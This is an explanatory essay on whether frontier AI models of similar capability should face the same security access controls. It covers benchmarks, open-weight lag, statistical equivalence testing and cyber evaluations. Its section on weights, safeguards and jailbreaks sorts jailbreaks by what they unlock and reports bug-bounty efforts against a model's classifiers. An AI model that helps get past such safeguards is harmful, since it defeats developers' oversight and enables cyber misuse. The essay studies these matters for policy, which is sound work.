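# Should frontier AI models be treated as equivalent for security purposes? Capability gaps, risk and access controls

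## What is being compared, and what access controls restrict

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A single model can write software, analyse documents, answer scientific questions and operate other programs on a user's behalf. Since April 2026, some developers have withheld their most capable models from the general public, mainly because the models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US government has added its own restrictions. Anyone who restricts one model has to decide what to do about others that perform about as well. A common answer is to treat them alike. Whether that is sound depends on how the models are alike and what harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

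There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, listed seven as of May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The list omits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in April and which belongs to a higher tier than the Anthropic model on the list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a broader definition. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the Forum counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a model can qualify while trailing the leader by most of a year. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have instead set thresholds for the number of computing operations used in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng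 and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) sets no such threshold and lets the boundary change with the tools and permissions around a model. Two models can therefore both count as "frontier" despite a gap in capability.

### Weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

A trained model consists largely of its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, keeps the parameters and lets others use the model only through a service it controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. (A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code.) *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. It cites a July estimate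 by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Whether a model's weights are closed or public determines who controls it after release. A developer that runs a closed model on its own service can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close an account or shut the service down. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this to copies that others hold. Defenders of open weights accept this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July signed by many technology companies, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", although it argues against prohibition.

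Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a released model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, combines several of them. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when the classifiers flag a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on this one's outputs). Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests.

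Classifiers miss some attacks and block some harmless requests, and the developer chooses which error to favour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request must look clearly safe to pass. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary programming requests. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

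A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one gets a request into the safety margin, where the help is unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks most of what the safeguards cover. Before the launch, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though Anthropic reported that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial window. These are the developer's own accounts of its product. Anthropic thinks full prevention is probably impossible and aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch.

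### Why finding flaws helps attackers and defenders

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Attackers and defenders both begin by reading the program, finding the mistake, and confirming that it is real, often by writing a working exploit. The defender then writes and distributes a fix, while the attacker tries to get in before users have installed it. It is therefore hard to tell from a request to find flaws in code whether an attacker or a defender is asking.

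Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the programme's first month, according to R&D World (2026), Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The model also wrote working exploits on its own. These bug counts measure how much a capable model can find, but not how many attacks the repairs prevented or how many flaws an attacker with equal access would have found first.

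People who agree on these facts still disagree about broad access. The signatories of the July letter hold that defenders need models comparable in capability to those attackers have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that broad access necessarily favours defence. In a post that Anthropic published three days after the letter's date, he gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, but vaccines and other countermeasures take years to deploy even in the best case. The main question is how long a defence takes once the danger is known. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, so the case for sharing is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, though the repair protects only those who install it.

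### Forms of access control

If a request does not reveal the purpose behind it, a developer can block the request for everyone, or it can check the person who makes it. Most access controls do one or the other. Six forms recur in the debates of 2026:

- Protecting the weights: the developer guards the parameter files against theft, because a thief could run the model without its filters or monitoring.
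- General release with safeguards: anyone may use the model through the developer's service, within limits on what it will help with.
- Vetted access: the developer releases the model, or its least restricted version, only to users whom it has checked and approved.
- Export licences: a government requires the developer to obtain permission before it supplies the model to foreign persons.
- Government review before release: officials receive the model early and test it before others can use it.
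- Withdrawal: the developer, by choice or under legal compulsion, switches off a model already in use.

All six relate to a recent example or a current concern. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists theft of weights by spies among the ways Chinese laboratories can benefit from American work. Vetted access began to spread in April 2026, with Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber for security specialists and its GPT-Rosalind for the life sciences. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) stresses that the arrangement is voluntary. It applies to "covered frontier models", those above a threshold that federal agencies are to set with a classified test of cyber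 capability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

A licensing rule for some users can lead a company to cut off all of them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person's use of Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that it is still unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

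Most of these controls cannot be applied to open-weight models. Officials can test such a model, or require a licence for it, before its developer publishes the weights. After publication, there is no central service where anyone could run a filter, check accounts or switch off access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints.

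### Equal in capability, equal in risk, equal in treatment

People who call two models "equivalent" may mean any of three things. Capability equivalence means that the models can do the same tasks equally well, within a stated margin and under stated conditions. Risk equivalence means that releasing either model, with its safeguards and form of access, leads to about the same expected harm. Equal treatment is a decision to apply the same access rule to both, which a government can make whether or not the models are equivalent in capability or risk.

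Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they perform effectively the same in the more than 95% of Fable sessions where no classifier intervenes. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Mythos 5 doesn't have those safeguards, and Anthropic considers it the strongest cyber model in the world. Anthropic therefore regarded the two releases as very different in risk and gave them different forms of access, but the Commerce Department's order put both under the same licence requirement.

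The two models are identical with the classifiers off, but what an ordinary customer can get from each differs greatly on the tasks that worry governments. An evaluator who reports that two models are "equally capable" therefore has to specify whether the comparison was made with the classifiers off or with ordinary customer access. A jailbreak can move a model from the second condition towards the first.

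Uplift is the increase in a user's chance of success at a task from using a model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, given the other models and tools available. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts unaided and in 30 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points. If the attacker could already succeed in 28 attempts with a model that anyone can use, the new model's uplift over unaided attempts is still 20 points, but its marginal risk, at least from this attacker, is small because it adds only two points to what the existing model provides.

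### The argument for treating similar models alike

The case for equal treatment usually runs through all three ideas, though its users seldom write out the steps:

1. Models with similar scores can do similar things.
2. Models that can do similar things pose similar risks.
3. Models that pose similar risks should face the same access rule.

It roughly follows that models with similar scores should face the same access rule. Evaluators can check the first premise by running models on further tasks. The second is a claim about the world, including who uses a model and what obstacles they face. The third is a principle of fairness and good administration, which evidence about models can't settle.

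The qualifier "more or less" matters because similarity weakens along a chain of comparisons. Suppose a regulator counts scores within five points of each other as similar. A model at 54 is then similar to models at 50 and 58, but those two are not similar to each other. A regulator who builds a class by adding each model that resembles an existing member can end up with members that have little in common. The same problem can arise when inferring similar ability from similar scores, and similar risk from similar ability, since a small gap in scores may hide a larger gap in ability, which may in turn hide a still larger gap in risk.

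A second feature of the argument, which has mattered more in practice, is that its third premise requires the same rule for both models without specifying which rule. People who start from a model that seems too dangerous to leave unrestricted will conclude that others like it need restricting too, while those who start from a model already in general use will conclude that restricting its equal is pointless or unfair.

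In 2026 people argued both for and against tighter controls. Amodei, in his July post, called for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". On the evening of the June order, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the capability behind the government's concern was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarises a related argument from supporters of open weights, that bad people will get such models regardless, so good people should have them for defence.

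The same company appears on both sides within seven weeks, but I think the two positions are compatible once it is clear what each equates.

Amodei asks for the same test for every capable model, with any restriction depending on the result. He writes that whether open models pose more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Anthropic's June objection concerned a single behaviour. The company claimed that weaker models could also find the few flaws that the reported jailbreak had brought out. It did not claim that GPT-5.5 matched Fable 5 overall, and it presented Fable 5 as the most capable model it had ever made generally available. This is an argument from marginal risk, which doesn't require the models to be similar or to have similar scores. Anthropic has since proposed including the idea in a common scale for jailbreaks, where a jailbreak rates low for "capability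 gain" if existing, widely available tools can do the same. The company had an obvious commercial interest in getting its product back, which is a reason for others to check the comparison.

The second premise is the most openly disputed. Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them, monitor their use or take them back. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the view that open models are inherently dangerous or riskier than equally powerful closed ones. The July letter adds that closed models, too, "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

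## When two models count as equally capable

The argument for treating similar models alike rests on the premise that models with similar scores can do similar things. A score normally comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes many such scores. These nearly equal results are good evidence that the two models were close in some general sense, but weaker evidence that they were close on any particular task, including the cyber tasks that led governments to consider restrictions.

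### What a general index measures

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, computes the index from 41 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of them, so the institute connects the benchmarks through models that have taken several. If models that do well on one benchmark mostly fail another, the other must be harder, and a good result on it counts for more. The institute then fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

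expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1 (invented figures). GPT-5.5 Pro should then score about 76% on it and Fable 5 about 78%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120, both should score between 98% and 99%, too close for an ordinary test to distinguish them. Evaluators call such a benchmark saturated. Epoch AI estimated that, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. By that rule, the 1.2-point gap between the two models corresponds to tasks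 about 18% longer.

Two models with the same overall capability index can have different strengths. A model's maths results might fit a capability of 160 while its overall index is only 155, because it does less well elsewhere. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, and many of the benchmarks in the cyber index are not in the general one. A near-tie on the general index is therefore weak evidence that two models have similar cyber skills, which are the skills that matter when a government restricts a model on cyber grounds.

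Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to estimate how much of the variation between models a single scale captures. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then finds further sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that account for as much as possible of what remains. The first sum captured about half the variance. Every benchmark that mattered to it had a positive weight, so it appears to measure general capability.

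The next component was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it had a recognisable pattern. It gave positive weights to tests of long tasks done on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components were consistent with noise. The analysis is older than the models now in dispute, and its author estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

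The author proposes two explanations for why the first component dominates. There may be one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything, or there may be many separate abilities, all of which developers pay to improve because customers want them. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. But if there is one ability, two models that tie overall should roughly tie everywhere, whereas if there are many, they can differ widely wherever only one developer invested. The author takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for many separate abilities.

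High correlations between benchmarks do not show that two models with similar overall scores are equally capable. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes the correlations up. Regulators usually need to compare models released around the same time, where the common upward trend is absent and differences in skill profile account for more of the remaining variation. Researchers have begun to account for these differences. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, extends the index from one scale to four skill axes.

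### How the order changes with the task

A model that leads a general ranking can still trail lower-ranked models on specific tasks, as happened in autumn 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, in November with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. It came first on four of the index's nine evaluations. It was behind Opus 5.5 on programming, at least when Opus ran inside Anthropic's own coding tool, and behind three other models on knowledge work. One of those three, Meta's Muse Wonder, scored nine points below Gemini on the overall index.

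Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But in Anthropic's own results, reproduced in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), it scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, behind Gemini 4 Carbon's 53.9%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Someone choosing a model for programming and someone choosing one for general use could reasonably disagree about which is best.

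Two models can also score alike on one cybersecurity test and far apart on another, and in cybersecurity the stakes for access are higher. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 on narrow tasks that each call for a single skill, such as exploiting a website. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the hardest tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits from descriptions of 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester, reports that Mythos Preview achieved a full takeover, the most severe outcome, on 16 to 18 of the flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two.

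Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) gives two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked level. Some evaluators had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before training was complete, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated. On about fifteen cyber benchmarks combined, including newer and harder ones, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but Epoch AI has no doubt that Mythos Preview is ahead in building exploits.

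Finding flaws is a different skill, and the evidence on it is thinner. No unsaturated benchmark measures it from source code alone. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they also had up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. A Mythos scan of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, gave its maintainers one low-severity flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The former penetration tester reads the curl result more narrowly, because curl offers attackers few ways in and had already been through many AI scans, and considers code like Firefox's a better test. The question of whether GPT-5.5 is as capable as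 Mythos Preview at cyber therefore has at least two answers, and the one for finding flaws is still open.

### Scores that depend on the set-up

Even on the same task, a score depends on the model's tools, its budget and the scoring rule, as well as the model itself. The software around a model, called a harness, gives it the task, records earlier steps and carries out the actions it chooses. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's working record.

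Both numbers are correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and that is the one to use for ranking models. The higher figure is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker can use whatever harness works best. A rule that ranks models on a standard harness could therefore put two models in the same class even though one gains far more from good tools.

Less visible evaluation settings also affect scores. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their exact prompts. The ten-point difference is larger than the gap between many rival models.

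Whether two models appear equally capable can depend on how many tokens evaluators let them use. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* describes a cap of 2.5 million tokens on tasks that take human experts more than eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six such tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on only five, but it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. On AISI's longer simulated attacks, results kept improving up to 100 million tokens, and recent models gained the most from the extra tokens, so a larger cap could open a gap between an older and a newer model.

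Two models that perform differently per attempt can still perform equally well for the same money. According to the same former penetration tester, GPT-5.5 costs considerably less to run than Mythos Preview, and XBOW, a security company that tested both, thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses.

The effect of the scoring rule is clearest in the work of METR, a non-profit that measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% chance of success. At 80% the figure was under four hours. No model does well at 95%, because all of them fail a few short tasks in the set. Two models could tie at 50% and differ at 80%, and a bank deciding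 whether to trust an automated tool would care about a different threshold from an attacker who can try again after each failure. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one and did not regard its figures as robust.

### Why finding no difference does not show equality

AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" allows an unusually clean comparison. A model starts with a foothold in an imitation corporate network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished two of ten in AISI's first report on it and three of ten in the figures AISI gave in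 May. At three out of ten each, the two models appear equal.

Ten attempts are very few, however. If a model finishes three of them, its true success rate could be well below or well above 30%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that a result leaves plausible:

| Model | Finished runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
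| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, May figures | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

If two models each succeed in three out of ten attempts, their true success rates could still be 15% and 50%, and neither result would be surprising. A conventional significance test on these results finds no difference, but a test on so few runs would usually miss even a large one. "No significant difference" means only that the data did not reveal a difference, though people often take it to mean that the models are the same.

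Showing equality takes a test built for the purpose. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin, and asks whether the data are strong enough to reject it in both directions. The evaluator has to choose the margin in advance. For two models with the same true success rate p, the number of runs that each needs is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(A + B)² / m²

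where m is the margin. A is 1.645, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring the models equivalent to 5%. B is 1.282, which gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the models really are equal (the test's power). With p = 0.3 and a margin of ten percentage points, n = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 2.927² / 0.01, or about 360 runs per model. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens a run, that could take up to 36 billion tokens for each model. A margin of 20 points would bring the number down to about 90, while a margin of five would raise it to more than 1,400. Ten runs each could only establish that two models are within about 60 points of each other, which is hardly worth knowing.

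The formula doesn't determine the margin. Suppose one model completes an attack 30% of the time and another 60%. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the attack, the gap is large. If the attacker can try ten times without consequences, the weaker model has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, and the gap nearly disappears. AISI's simulation resembles the second case, since it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

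The small number of runs also makes it hard to show that two models differ. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, twice as many as GPT-5.5, but if both had the same true rate, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The belief that Mythos Preview is stronger rests on several results together. Its newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, where the sample is 41 flaws rather than ten runs, the gap is too large for chance to be a good explanation. Counting partial progress also gets more information out of each run. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Counting only finished attacks would have shown little about how the two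 compare.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the first results than ten runs could support. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) bases the claim in its title on AISI's comparable results for the two models. Those scores came largely from exploiting weaknesses and moving through networks, which differs from finding unknown flaws in software. The result that made Mythos Preview look equal also came from a version that Anthropic's partners were not using.

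### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

AISLE, a security company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, made a bolder claim of equality. In April 2026 Anthropic had presented a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD as a leading example of what Mythos Preview could do. The flaw was 17 years old and let an outsider take full control of machines running a common file-sharing service. Fort, AISLE's founder, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that eight out of eight smaller models also detected it. One of them used only 3.6 billion active parameters, a tiny fraction of what the largest models use, and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Fort concluded that a company's advantage in this field lies in the system around the model rather than the model itself.

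Fort's team gave each model only the function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and which value came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. Each model answered once, without tools. Someone searching FreeBSD's core, which has about 7.5 million lines of code, does not know which function to look at or whether there is a flaw to find. Fort acknowledges that the tests give an upper bound on what the models would manage alone.

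The models also raised false alarms. After a reader pointed out the problem, Fort's team gave each model the repaired, safe version of the function three times. Only GPT-OSS-120b correctly called the code safe every time. The smallest model reported a flaw on all three runs. A model that reports a flaw in both versions has not shown that it can tell them apart, so its success on the original is much weaker evidence of skill than "eight out of eight" suggests.

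False alarms matter far more in a search than in a test with a known answer. Suppose 35 files in a system of 35,000 contain a serious flaw, and a model catches all 35 but flags a tenth of the safe files. It will produce about 3,500 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. The same model could get a perfect score on a test made up only of flawed code.

A second flaw that Anthropic had showcased was much harder to see. It had been in OpenBSD, another operating system, for 27 years, and spotting it takes careful reasoning about how numbers wrap around when they grow too large. One of the small models recovered all of this reasoning and another recovered part of it, though the prompt had told them to consider wraparound. The former penetration tester's essay describes a less generous version of the test, run by Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools. Semgrep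 gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and a set of tools, and asked them simply to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

Fort responded by building the missing search, a simple scanner described in *System Over Model*. It sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, has the model write a short security briefing and then look for flaws, and puts each finding through several rounds of sceptical review. The instructions describe common types of flaw but not where to look. Fort's team first tried the scanner on only the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in three of three runs, and the smallest model found it in two of three. Neither raised a false alarm on the repaired version. The review rounds had therefore removed much of the false-alarm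 problem, which supports Fort's view that the system accounts for a good part of the results.

The team then scanned the whole FreeBSD core, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. The team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings more closely with AI coding assistants and reported several as real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. The scanner also found a memory error that had been in the code for about 26 years, though its severity was still undecided when Fort wrote. The scans and tests cost less than $100 in total.

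This result is much stronger than the original one. It shows that cheap models can find real flaws without being told where to look, but not that they match Mythos Preview. People and other AI tools did part of the review. Fort does not report that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, and he writes that it would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE has found by other means. In an independent test, *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the known flaw at first, but a second run made that less clear. With so few runs, neither a single miss nor a single hit is strong evidence of what the models can do.

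AISLE has since noted that a public tally kept at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks it first in the world in three of eight categories of AI-assisted flaw discovery, ahead of Anthropic and Google. Fort takes the tally as clear evidence that Mythos is not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than much cheaper models. But the tally compares whole organisations rather than models. It counts the flaws each has found and disclosed, and AISLE's total also reflects its staff, its choice of targets and the time it has spent running its system on live software, which it has done since mid-2025. AISLE acknowledges that the tally omits findings still under embargo. The tally is good evidence that an expert team with cheaper models can compete with a laboratory that has a better one.

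Neither study tested whether the small models could build a working attack. In the FreeBSD case, the flaw left too little room for the whole attack in one message, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 requests. When Fort's team described the constraint to the smaller models, none proposed that solution. Several suggested plausible-looking alternatives, but nobody ran them. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview may be better than the other models at building attacks, but argues that defenders seldom need that ability.

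People who repeat the claim tend to drop that qualification. In June, R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes tiered access, cited the eight-out-of-eight result as evidence that attackers with models at "capability parity" were no longer a theoretical concern. Its next sentence is more careful and refers only to identifying certain flaws. Fort's first test supports only this narrower claim, and only for a function that someone has already picked out.

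## How far open-weight models trail the leading closed models

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Other estimates from the same year range from two to eight months. Much of this variation comes from how each evaluator measures the lag, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing the methods used.

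### Turning scores into months

A capability lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later model that matches it on a given test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag for each major open-weight model by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first had the same score or a higher one to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis keeps on a common scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

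On 3 December Raschka counted 93 days for the same two models. The gap to Fable 5.1 had grown by a day each day because no better open-weight model had appeared. The 64-day figure measures how fast an open developer caught up, but the age of the best freely downloadable capability, 93 days by then, matters more to someone asking what an attacker can use today.

The rule for matching an open model to a closed one also affects the measured lag. In an invented example, closed models score 300 in January, 320 in April and 340 in July, and an open model scores 325 in October. Raschka's rule matches the open model to the July model, the first closed model to reach 325, so the lag is three months. An evaluator who uses the latest closed model that the open one has beaten would pick the April model and report six months. Drawing a straight line between the April and July scores gives a lag of a little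 over five months.

Statistical noise shortens the apparent lag further, and the less precise the test, the larger the effect. If the test can't distinguish a score of 325 from one of 340, an evaluator may conclude that the open model matches the July model.

The measured gap also depends on which models are compared. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Developers of open-weight models may also offer a model through their own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

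CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines many tests into a single capability score, measured in points, before comparing models. It uses a simpler version of Epoch AI's curve, in which each task has its own difficulty but not its own steepness. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

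CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported scores roughly level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Both sets of scores can be accurate, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing the results and included tests that are not public. On GPQA Diamond, a public test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

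### The UK study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, with a series of closed ones. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model at its release. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen are suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 to apprentices, 19 to practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight to experts with more than ten years' experience.

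GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert-level comparison includes only eight tasks. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, from five months earlier. The open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

The second test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months before it and wasn't among the leading cyber models even then. V4 Pro must therefore have trailed the leading models by at least seven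 months on this test, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular step, or it may have failed to keep track of a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasts because better software around the model might fix the second problem.

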